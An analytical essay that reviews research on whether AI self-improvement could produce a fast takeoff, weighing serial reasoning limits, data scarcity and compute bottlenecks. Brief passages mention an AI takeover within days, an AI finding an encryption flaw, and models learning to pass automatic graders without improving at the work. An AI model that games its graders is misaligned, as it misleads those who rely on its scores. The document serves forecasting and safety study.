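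The problems in P that are hardest to parallelise are called P-complete. A computer can efficiently translate any problem in P into any P-complete problem, so a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would give fast parallel methods for everything in P. The standard example is finding the output of a circuit of logic gates from its inputs. Working through the gates in order is easy, but each gate's output depends on earlier ones, and nobody knows a general way to skip far ahead. Predicting the state of certain simple grids of cells, which change according to eight rules, is equally hard to parallelise.

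Theorists have proved that if any problem in P resists parallel work, then the P-complete ones do. They have not proved that such problems exist, but most believe it, and Liu and colleagues assume it.

In 1988, the physicist Charles Bennett applied a similar idea to objects. An object's logical depth is roughly the time a computer needs to produce it from its shortest description. A million zeros are shallow because a tiny program prints them quickly, and so are a million random digits, because their shortest description is the digits themselves. A deep object has a short description but takes a long time to compute from it. Bennett proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn shallow objects into deep ones. This result resembles OMN's claim that knowledge has to come from somewhere, but Bennett's measure counts computing time in general, and nobody has a practical way to apply it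 to a scientific theory.

None of this shows that research requires a long chain of steps. Liu and colleagues note that their results describe the worst case, so a parallel method may still solve most of the examples that come up in practice or find approximate answers that are good enough. For problems outside P, the total amount of computation also usually matters more than its order.

They do hypothesise that answering mathematical questions is inherently serial, because even school word problems resemble circuits in which each quantity depends on earlier ones. But P-completeness describes how difficulty grows as problems get larger, not how many steps a particular problem takes or how long each step lasts. A chain of a million steps takes only a millisecond if each step takes a nanosecond.

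Researchers can also shorten a chain of reasoning by guessing an intermediate result. A mathematician who suspects that a lemma is true can work out its consequences while a colleague tries to prove it, which turns one long chain into two shorter ones. Liu and colleagues point out that if the guesses are random, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain. But a more intelligent system would guess better, so copies of it could do in parallel some work that people have to do in order. That weakens the middle claim, because better AI would then shorten the slow step.

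### Serial speed as AI's advantage

People who expect a fast takeoff can accept that much thinking is serial, because computers perform serial steps far faster than brains do. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats time as an economic resource, which he calls "serial causal depth", the ability of events to happen one after another. For example, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Neurons fire about 100 times a second, so a person can perform at most about 100 serial steps in that time. A computer processor of 2013 could perform about 10¹⁴ serial steps in a day. A conversation with one remark every five seconds for the past 150,000 years would contain only about 10¹² remarks.

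Yudkowsky also thinks that science benefits much more from extra time than from extra people. The number of scientists has grown enormously, but in his judgement the rate of real progress has stayed roughly constant. He compares this with a chess game in 1999 between the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. The team played far better than its strongest individual members could have, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. (He could read the team's online discussions, which Yudkowsky acknowledges makes the example much weaker.)

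One explanation is that science is inherently serial, since the most important discoveries depend on earlier ones. If so, running a million copies of an AI would speed up research by far less than a millionfold. Yudkowsky finds it more plausible that human institutions waste most of the extra people. Copies of an AI could avoid some of that waste by sharing what they know directly. The historical record fits both explanations, so we can't tell from it how well AI research would divide among copies.

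According to the reading group's notes in *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes a "speed superintelligence", which does what a human mind does, only faster, from a "collective superintelligence", which combines many smaller minds and works best on tasks that divide into parts. The notes suggest that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well, by working through the parts in turn, but a collective can't do everything a comparable fast mind can.

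The argument for a fast takeoff is that once AI systems can do research, they can work through decades of theory and software development in a year, because each step takes them a fraction of the time it takes people. Some of what they discover will also make them faster. One objection is that extra thinking brings diminishing returns, as in chess, where each doubling of a program's thinking time adds a roughly constant amount to its rating. But human research has diminishing returns too, and the theory of the next century will presumably still be far ahead of today's. If AI compressed that century into a year, the result would be dramatic even if the last decades added less than the first.

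Yudkowsky doubted that faster hardware would keep driving an intelligence explosion, because the serial speed of processors had barely increased since 2004. He expected better algorithms to matter more. The first advanced AI would probably take many more steps per thought than it needed, and cutting the unnecessary ones could make it think much faster on the same chips.

Research on human expertise suggests that experience can replace some step-by-step reasoning. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, describes expertise as a stock of mental representations and the ability to run simulations with them. A novice firefighter has to reason step by step and often gets it wrong, while an experienced one recognises a typical garage fire and knows at once what matters. In an unfamiliar case, the expert imagines how different plans would turn out,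 but human simulations tend to be limited to about three causal factors and six changes of state. An AI with a larger working memory could run much bigger simulations.

Much of this agrees with OMN, because the expert's recognition is knowledge gained through earlier work. The disagreement is over how long that work has to take. People need practice with feedback, but the feedback need not come from the outside world. Chess players improve by predicting grandmasters' moves in published games and then checking what was played. An AI could do this with huge numbers of records at once. Sotala found no practical lower bound on how long an AI would need to become superhuman, and concluded that a takeover within days or weeks remained plausible. Failing to find a lower bound doesn't show that there is none, particularly in a review based mainly on human psychology.

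### One long chain or many short ones

Inference-time reasoning is the computation a trained model does to think about a problem before it answers. A language model thinks in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, and each new token depends on the ones before it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) distinguishes sequential methods, in which later computations build on earlier ones, from parallel methods, in which separate attempts run independently and a vote or some other rule selects an answer. Parallel attempts add hardly any serial time. If they worked as well as long chains of reasoning, a company with enough chips could avoid most of the delay from serial thinking.

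On some problems, short chains of thought are a very poor substitute for long ones. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of links in a maze-like network and asked which of two destinations a starting point was connected to. The mazes had up to five stages, each with dead ends or detours. Small models that had learned to search and backtrack, which takes a long chain of thought, solved the five-stage maze every time. Models that had learned to write out only the shortest path almost always took a wrong turn.

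The researchers found that many short attempts succeed about as often as expected by chance. For a maze with d stages, the probability that one attempt finds the shortest path is 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)). With five stages, that is 1 in 768. By the same formula, it would be about 1 in 786,000 with ten stages, while a full search would be only about twice as long.

The same study tested three larger reasoning models, each with about 32 billion parameters, on a two-stage maze. The models did no better than guessing until they used roughly a thousand tokens of thought, and voting among many shorter attempts didn't help. But Mirtaheri and colleagues conclude that once chains are long enough, it is better to use extra computation for more attempts than for longer chains. They also stress that their results apply to one kind of problem.

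Evidence from broader tests is mixed. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared chains of attempts, each building on previous ones, with independent attempts that used the same total number of tokens. Across five open models and three reasoning benchmarks, the chains did better in 95.6% of configurations. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long tasks that required many correct steps. Voting among short answers helped only slightly, and much less than letting the model think for the same number of tokens.

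*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found the opposite on three sets of mathematics problems. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, parallel attempts were around 22% more accurate than a single attempt in which the researchers kept prompting the model to think longer. The extra thinking could even make the answers worse.

These studies probably conflict because they lengthened the chains in different ways. Extra steps can help if the problem needs them and the model has been trained to use them. Forcing a model to continue after it has finished reasoning may just give it more chances to abandon a correct answer. *Continually self-improving AI* uses a similar method, replacing the marker that ends the model's thinking with the word "Wait". Its model's accuracy rose with more thinking, but pushing the model past its usual stopping point as many as six times worked only to some extent. The useful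 amount of serial thinking therefore depends on the model as well as the problem.

Parallel attempts also have diminishing returns. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that once a model has solved the easy problems, each additional one often takes exponentially more computation, so performance levels off at any practical budget. Extra attempts help most when a single attempt already has a reasonable chance of success and somebody can recognise the right answer.

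Neither approach adds information the model lacks. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested models on questions that depend mostly on remembering facts. Longer thinking didn't reliably help, and voting among up to 15 answers didn't consistently improve accuracy for most models. Voting did reduce false answers, apparently because it changed how often the models answered at all. This is the same limit as in the webcam dispute, except that here the fact may exist outside the model, so a search tool could supply it.

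Together, these studies provide good evidence that parallel computation can't always replace serial thinking, even when both use the same amount of computation. They don't show that serial thinking takes a long time. Most of the chains contained thousands of tokens, which a model can write in minutes. The tasks were puzzles and exam questions, and the open models tested were much weaker than the best systems of late 2026.

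### How long the chains would take

How many days the steps take depends on how quickly a model generates tokens that each depend on the ones before. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post written when the H100 was Nvidia's latest AI chip, gave a figure of about 50 tokens a second. It pointed out that a processor's clock speed, at billions of cycles a second, is a very misleading guide to how fast an AI thinks. Companies can make individual answers faster by serving fewer users at once, and some chips are designed for speed. Liu and colleagues give the example of a processor that Cerebras makes from an entire silicon wafer, which keeps data close to where the calculations happen.

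Suppose a discovery takes 10 million tokens of thought, each of which depends on the one before. At 100 tokens a second, the AI needs about 28 hours. A million extra copies wouldn't shorten this, but a chip ten times faster would cut it to under three hours.

| Dependent tokens | At 50 a second | At 100 a second | At 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 56 hours | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
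| 100 million | 23 days | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 1 billion | 231 days | 116 days | 12 days |
| 10 billion | 6.3 years | 3.2 years | 116 days |

A scientist who thought in words at the pace of ordinary speech, about 150 a minute, for 2,000 hours a year would get through a little under a billion tokens in a 40-year career. An AI that generated 100 tokens a second would get through the same number in less than four months. The comparison is crude, because people don't think only in words and a token of AI reasoning may accomplish more or less than a token of human thought. But it suggests that serial thinking alone would rule out a fast takeoff only if reaching superintelligence required at least several scientific careers' worth of thinking, one after another, with no shortcuts and no faster chips. That may be true, but none of the arguments above establish it.

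The same arithmetic can also turn the time a discovery took into an upper limit on its serial part, even if nobody knows how the copies of an AI divided the work. Suppose copies that each generate 100 tokens a second find a flaw in an encryption scheme after three days. However many copies worked on the problem, no chain of dependent tokens can have been longer than about 26 million. This limit wouldn't carry over to every field. Finding such a flaw is mathematics that needs no laboratory, and the AI could skip steps by drawing on decades of published cryptography.

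## How quickly can an AI absorb knowledge that no human has written down?

An AI can learn cryptography from decades of papers, textbooks and code, but a technique that an AI invented last week has perhaps one write-up and a program. During a takeoff, AI systems would depend more and more on techniques that new.

Language models rarely master a concept from the paper that introduced it alone. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the example of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Models know it well because their training text includes millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs that explain or use it. Models also learn by practice, through reinforcement learning. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, but a model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times. A computer scores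 the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, says that each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write example solutions and marking schemes.

### Three kinds of data shortage

Forethought's essay distinguishes three ways in which a company can run short of data:

- **Quantity.** The company needs more of what it already has, such as more encyclopedia articles or more coding exercises of the same difficulty.
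- **Quality.** The company has examples of a skill, but they aren't good enough. It may have students' solutions to hard mathematics problems and need experts' solutions.
- **Coverage.** The company has no examples of the skill at all. It may have plenty of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how analysts build them.

Forethought doesn't expect quantity to hold back a software intelligence explosion. Software progress means reaching the same ability with less computation and less data, so forecasts that extrapolate it don't assume an ever larger supply of text. Researchers can also use the same data in every experiment. (Some algorithms pay off only in larger training runs, but Forethought counts that as a shortage of compute.)

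Data quality and coverage are more serious concerns. Forethought concedes that much of the measured progress in software efficiency may have come from better data. If so, estimates of the returns to research partly reflect a supply of human expertise that AI will eventually exhaust.

### The paradigm tax

Forethought's argument about coverage starts from the point where a company's AI systems alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers alone. The systems would probably reach that point with very uneven abilities. Their numbers, speed and knowledge would make up for poor sample efficiency, meaning that they need a lot of data to learn something new.

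An AI trained on human writing would be good at research on Transformers because people have written so much about them. If it then invents a better design, the next model will have no textbooks on that design and no years of other people's code to learn from. It may therefore be worse than human researchers at using the technique that was supposed to speed up progress. Forethought calls this disadvantage the "paradigm tax".

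A company can teach an AI an unfamiliar technique by having AI write thousands of varied examples, or by finding training methods that need fewer of them. Both are forms of machine digestion. The company can also skip techniques that are too unfamiliar, but then it loses whatever they would have contributed.

People also take time to absorb new knowledge. Forethought notes that physicists understand general relativity far better now than Einstein did in 1917, and that no human has ten years' experience with a new technique. Thousands of copies of an AI could practise a new technique at the same time, so AI may eventually learn new paradigms much faster than people.

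A reader of the essay suggested that an intelligence explosion may not be able to start until AI reaches roughly human sample efficiency. Good judgement about which research to pursue has to keep up with a changing field, and there is never much data about the newest part of it. Forethought answers a similar objection by saying that people would keep doing those parts of the work at first, and that AI without their help could get by with constant testing and very long reasoning. That seems workable for a while, but the AI would still depend on slow work in the areas where it most needed to speed up.

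### How much data does learning take?

Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many and perhaps a million times. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a model learns far more subjects than any person does, but models also need a lot of data to add one more skill. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel calculates that even if all 16 years of the teenager's earlier experience count as training, self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times more.

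Making models bigger wouldn't close the gap. A standard formula for a language model's prediction error, or loss, is

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Extra parameters shrink only the middle term. In a model that balances size and data efficiently, the last two terms are of similar size, so removing the middle one entirely would let the last one roughly double without raising the loss. With the constants that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022, Patel finds that even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed only about tenfold.

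Better training methods may help more. The simplest is to reuse text. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), earlier experiments found that training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as training on fresh text, but the gains fade quickly after that. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how much a model could learn with unlimited computing power from 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to be about as much language as Patel's adult has encountered.

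With ordinary methods, models that were too large or saw the text too often began to memorise it and got worse at predicting new text. Kim and colleagues prevented this by penalising large parameters up to about 30 times more strongly than usual. They improved the results further by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Extrapolating to infinitely many models of infinite size, they estimate that the combined method needs 5.17 times less data than the standard one. In a separate test on mathematical text, averaged models that had seen 4 billion tokens did better than a model trained in the usual way on 73 billion. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold gain in data efficiency within a few weeks, with 100 million tokens giving the performance that previously required a billion.

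These are large gains for simple changes, and they suggest that nobody had tried very hard while text was plentiful. Closing the whole gap with human learners would still require combining five or six tenfold improvements, and nothing so far shows that their effects would multiply.

The methods also save data by using more computation. That suits companies whose supply of chips is growing faster than the web, but in a software intelligence explosion the number of chips is fixed, and chips used to train extra models can't run experiments. Training may also take longer. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that training on repeated text works better when the model processes fewer examples between updates. The training then needs more updates, one after another, so adding chips may be a poor way to meet a deadline when data are scarce.

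### Can an AI write its own textbooks?

If a new technique has no literature, the obvious solution is to have AI write one. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), Lin, Berges and colleagues tested how well a small model with 8 billion parameters could learn obscure facts from Wikipedia articles and then answer questions without access to them. In the most successful method, a model proposed ways to study each article, such as making a timeline or linking a fact to related ones, and then wrote the study material.

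| Training material | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original training | 7% |
| The articles, repeated | 16% |
| Paraphrases of the articles | 26% |
| Questions and answers about the articles | 48% |
| Self-made study material | 66% |

The last result matches the same model's performance when it was given the right article. *Continually self-improving AI* also reports that further training on a small set of documents did little until the researchers expanded the documents into a larger synthetic set.

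Lin and colleagues generated about 4 billion words for each artificial method. The articles made up roughly 0.1% of Wikipedia's 6 million, so each article got about 700,000 words of notes. For a later model, the team generated a trillion tokens to cover all of Wikipedia.

But this work divides easily among copies. At 100 tokens a second each, 10,000 copies would write 4 billion words in about an hour and a half, and 100,000 copies would write a trillion tokens in a little over a day. An AI company could have that many copies or more during an intelligence explosion. Producing the text would then take a lot of computation but very little serial time, so it would lend little support to the middle claim.

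Some kinds of artificial data take several rounds to produce. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), the researchers train a model until it stops improving, then adjust the text generator to target what the model hasn't learned yet. They can't generate the next batch until that round of training ends.

A more basic limit is that Lin and colleagues' study material restated facts that the articles already contained. A textbook on a new training method would have to cover when the method fails and how it interacts with other methods, which nobody knows until somebody has tried it. The self-made material was also less effective on benchmark questions about company accounts. The model answered 27% correctly after studying it, compared with 44% when given the documents, because many of the questions required reasoning with the facts as well as remembering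 them.

### Learning while working

A model may not need to store a new technique permanently if it can read the documentation while it works. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 sets of documents containing invented or very obscure knowledge, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for an unfamiliar drone system. Without the documents, one model solved under 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. On tasks that required finding patterns in experimental data or understanding a simulated environment, the average was about 11%.

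Those scores make the models look worse than they were, because an answer had to meet every criterion to pass, and there were about 17 on average. The models also date from late 2025. But setting GPT-5.1 to reason for longer raised its score by only 2.5 percentage points, and *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) found that twelve more elaborate methods gained little over giving a model the full documents.

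Two studies of obscure programming languages are more informative about the paradigm tax, because they compare reading with practice. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) took 80 short programming problems that the best models solve every time in Python and asked models to solve them in five deliberately awkward languages with hardly any published code. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had 684,596 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays. Even with full documentation, no model solved more than about 11% of the problems in any of the five languages. Providing three worked examples raised scores by less than one percentage point on average.

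A few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested models on the same problems in four of the languages, but let them save files and run their programs any number of times. GPT-5.4, which was also in the first study, now solved 99.7%.

It mostly did so by avoiding the unfamiliar languages. For the two that are hardest to write directly, the strongest models wrote Python programs that generated the code. When the researchers banned this, the number of Brainfuck problems GPT-5.4 solved fell from 79 of 80 to 29, and the number Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved fell from 64 to 27. The models had used what they already knew, which isn't quite the same as learning the new language.

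The researchers then tried to pass the trick on to weaker models, first as written advice, then as advice plus a small library of working code. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems each model solved.

| Model | No help | Written advice | Advice and working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

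For AI research, this mostly supports the case for a fast takeoff. A new training method can come with working code that the next model can try immediately. If most new techniques can be built from familiar parts, the paradigm tax may be small. It would be larger for an idea that is hard to express in terms of older ones, as Brainfuck was when models had to write it directly.

Models have more trouble learning from experience over a series of tasks. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench* (a different test from CL-bench), had models do related tasks in sequence, then compared their scores with those of the same models starting each task afresh. In one series, a model had to answer 40 questions about a database with confusing labels, and halfway through, the researchers changed some of the labels. They measured

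gain = (score with experience − score without) / (best possible score − score without)

so a gain of 100% would mean that experience had taught the model everything there was to learn. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in view, gained 25.4%. Special memory software generally did no better, and models often stuck to early mistakes despite feedback that they were wrong. In a series based on medical studies, misleading correlations kept the gain close to zero. All the systems stored their experience as text, and the study didn't test methods that update the network itself.

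### Beyond the best human examples

AI companies increasingly pay for data from skilled professionals. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Forethought argues that this approach has a limit, which it calls the "human-quality ceiling". Once AI is better than the best experts, it can learn little from their examples and has to create better ones itself.

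AI can learn things that no human expert knows, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. People can already write tests for programming tasks that they couldn't solve themselves. An AI can also think about a problem for a long time and then train on its best answer, so that its successor reaches the same standard with less thought. But both methods take more work than recording an expert, so Forethought expects a one-time slowdown as AI passes the level of human experts.

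Forethought also suggests, more optimistically, that data may already have been getting harder to improve as they approach the ceiling. Past trends would then include that slowdown, and progress beyond the ceiling could accelerate more than those trends suggest. Forethought leans towards the less optimistic view. It also finds it plausible that software progress hasn't slowed in the areas where data are already near the ceiling, in which case the effect is probably small.

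This argument depends on good tests, which are hard to write even for software. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a popular coding test. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) An AI that trains on such scores may get better at passing the test without improving as much at the work.

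### Do learning methods carry over to new fields?

An AI could far exceed people at AI research and still know too little about other work, such as running a hospital, to count as superintelligent. Forethought replies that such an AI could invent a much more efficient way to learn and then use it everywhere. Learning methods can work across very different tasks. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method was used to train networks that mastered each game. The Transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, yet people can learn string theory.

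AI companies could also test whether a learning method generalizes by developing it on some digital tasks and trying it on very different ones. Collecting the remaining data might then be quick. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience in each occupation to learn from.

The examples show that learning methods can transfer, but most don't show that efficient learning does. The Transformer still needed a lot of data when it was applied to new domains. Patel points out that people learn to operate a robot arm within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended tasks. AlphaZero could generate unlimited data because board games have exact rules. Human learning is the strongest example because it is both broad and efficient, but it shows only that such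 a method exists, not how quickly AI could find one.

Reed objects that for most tasks the data don't exist, and no improvement in sample efficiency can make up for that. The web is full of strategy advice for board games, but a model that learns to predict this advice well is learning to write about the games rather than how to win them. Some information, such as whether customers will want a new product, doesn't exist until people react to it. Reed also doubts that AI researchers could tell which of two learning methods is better without testing them on a varied set of real problems.

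This is a strong argument against a rapid jump from superhuman AI research to superintelligence in every field. It is weaker against the software intelligence explosion itself, because an AI company does real AI research and can see whether a new method works there. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a news article on the dispute, Reed replies that AI research also depends on skills that nobody has recorded, such as running huge clusters of chips. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, gathering enough data would take months and the first attempt would fail. Tom Davidson of Forethought answers that with so much money at stake, someone will find a way. The head of a company that builds practice environments for AI told Transformer that expert time limits how fast they can be made, and that rushing would "just produce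 slop".

### A constant handicap and a growing one

Forethought's most general reply is that missing data can slow every step without stopping acceleration. In its example, AI would take four months to get from human level to somewhat beyond it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data shortages made each stage 50% longer, the stages would take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second would still take a quarter as long as the first.

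Suppose that equal improvements take 12, 8 and 5.3 months and so on, each step taking two thirds as long as the last. Infinitely many steps would then take 12/(1 − 2/3) = 36 months in total. If every step takes 50% longer, the total is 54 months, and progress still accelerates. But if the slowdown factor starts at 1 and grows 1.5-fold with each step, it cancels the speed-up. The second step takes 8 × 1.5 = 12 months, the third takes 5.3 × 2.25 = 12 months, and every later step takes 12 months too.

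| Handicap | First three steps, in months | Total for all steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 8, 5.3 | 36 months |
| 50% extra at first, with the extra share halving at each step | 18, 10, 6 | 45 months |
| 50% extra at every step | 18, 12, 8 | 54 months |
| None at first, then growing 1.2-fold at each step | 12, 9.6, 7.7 | 60 months |
| None at first, then growing 1.5-fold at each step | 12, 12, 12 | no limit |
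| None at first, then growing 1.7-fold at each step | 12, 13.6, 15.4 | no limit |

(The finite totals assume that steps can become as short as they like, which a minimum time per round would prevent.)

If each step would take q times as long as the one before without the handicap, and the handicap grows h-fold per step, progress accelerates only if q × h is below 1. The weaker the acceleration, the less the handicap has to grow to stop it. In the growth model, returns to research of 2 make each doubling of efficiency take 0.71 times as long as the last, so the handicap would have to grow by 41% per doubling to end the acceleration. If the returns are 1.25, growth of 15% is enough.

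Forethought argues that the handicap stays roughly constant because no step above the human ceiling, early or late, can draw on human examples. This shows that the loss of human data doesn't get worse by itself, but replacing that data could still take more effort at each step. The first successor to the Transformer will probably share a lot with it, so human writing will still help. The next successor may share less with the Transformer, and AI will have to learn it from material written by models that had only recently learned the previous design.

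The essay also gives a reason to expect the handicap to shrink. Once a company has a learning method that can master a new concept from a few write-ups, it can reuse that method for every later concept, so most of the paradigm tax applies only once. The study of coding agents partly supports this. Six models that scored between 73% and 80% on a standard programming test scored between 11% and 99.7% on the obscure languages, so the same unfamiliarity was a huge handicap for some and almost none for the best. However, every model faced the same languages, whereas in a takeoff each generation would face ideas further from anything people had written about.

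Newer or larger models aren't always better at learning. GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 on CL-bench, and Claude Opus 4.7 gained less from experience than the smaller Sonnet 4.6 on Continual Learning Bench.

The amount of knowledge to absorb also grows. When Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many Wikipedia articles to the training material, the model remembered much less about the original ones. They restored its performance with a higher learning rate and more general text, but the largest run took 200,000 training steps, of which only 5,000 were on the original articles. If every new model has to learn everything that earlier AI systems discovered, each round requires more training than the last. Progress can then keep accelerating only if learning becomes more efficient quickly enough to compensate.

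None of these studies measures the handicap across successive generations, so they can't show which row of the table is closest to the truth. I think a constant or shrinking handicap is more likely for AI software research, because new methods come with code that a model can run immediately.

That judgement rests on short tests on small problems, and the case is weaker in fields where a model can't check its work so quickly. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion, but this too is a judgement rather than a calculation.

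AI companies could measure the handicap directly by giving each new model a technique invented after its training data were collected, and recording how much data and computation it needs to use that technique as well as it uses an older one. If the amount needed rises with each generation by more than progress would otherwise speed up, acceleration will end. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes a related test, which would separate how much data and algorithms each contributed to past software gains. The more of those gains came from human data, the less they reveal about how fast AI would improve without it.

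## Do AI researchers run short of experiments before they run short of ideas?

Machine learning theory rarely predicts which of two new training methods will work better, so researchers have to train models with both and compare them. These trials use experimental compute, the computing power used to test research ideas rather than to train or serve a finished model. AI companies use a lot of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs.

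For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, which would give a company 900 times as much cognitive labour. Forethought concluded from the answers that the compute and time needed for experiments would probably hold progress back, but that AI could learn much more from the same compute.

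Researchers already save compute by trying ideas on small models first, but a small trial may mislead them about a large model. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a finding that filtering the training text helps when computation is scarce, but that with enough computation it is best not to filter. Testing changes separately can also mislead researchers about how well they work together. In one set of experiments, several changes to the Transformer would have made training 3.5 times more efficient if their individual gains had multiplied, but combining them made it only 1.3 times more efficient.

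### How well one input replaces another

Whether a shortage of experiments limits AI research depends on how well extra thinking can make up for it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will increase its compute per researcher by σ percent.

The usual formula is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

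F = (γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is research compute, L is cognitive labour, γ is the weight on compute, and F is the effective research effort that compute and labour produce together. Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays at 1, and labour rises from 1 to 100.

- If σ is 2, then ρ is 1/2 and F = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. The inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can raise research effort to any level.
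- If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and F = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 1.98. The inputs are complements, and no amount of labour can raise research effort above 2.

The table shows how much research effort rises when compute stays fixed and the weights are equal.

| σ | With 1,000 times the labour | With a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 4.9 times | 5.6 times | 5.7 times |
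| 0.83 | 10 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | 109 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 1,000 times | none |
| 2 | 266 times | about 250,000 times | none |

A ceiling like this supports the middle claim, that digestion limits how much more intelligence can speed up progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the long-run result is worse for a fast takeoff. If σ is above 1, a software intelligence explosion needs only returns to research above 1, as in the simpler growth model. If σ is below 1, research effort approaches its ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress speeds up for a while and then slows down. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. But in that case a fixed team of human researchers could produce one alone, which Whitfill and Wu find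 implausible.

### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from the choices of four companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year. They collected data on staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used in each company's training runs, and looked at how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

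Their first specification treats every unit of research compute alike and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. It replaces raw compute with the number of such experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute used in its main training runs. This gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

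The two estimates give opposite results because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Over the decade, the price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their spending. When buyers spend a growing share of their money on the input that is getting cheaper, they are substituting it for the other. But training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If the input is near-frontier experiments rather than compute, the companies spent a growing share of their money on the input that was getting more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

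The data can't show which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute was 1 to 3 in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year. (Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of 9 to 1 for the same year, which may count more kinds of work as research.) If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would do no harm. However, a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, so the second specification has no data on how companies respond when it does. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

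The first estimate isn't secure either. It stayed well above 1 in most of their checks, but fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although a σ below 1 makes the inputs complements rather than substitutes. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would cap the speed-up at around 300 times, a limit that would hardly matter early in a takeoff.

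### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to a version of the objection that borrows σ from other industries. One estimate of σ for American manufacturing is 0.7, which would limit AI software progress to about six times its present pace, however many AI researchers a company had. Estimates from across the economy imply limits between 2 and about 100 times the present pace.

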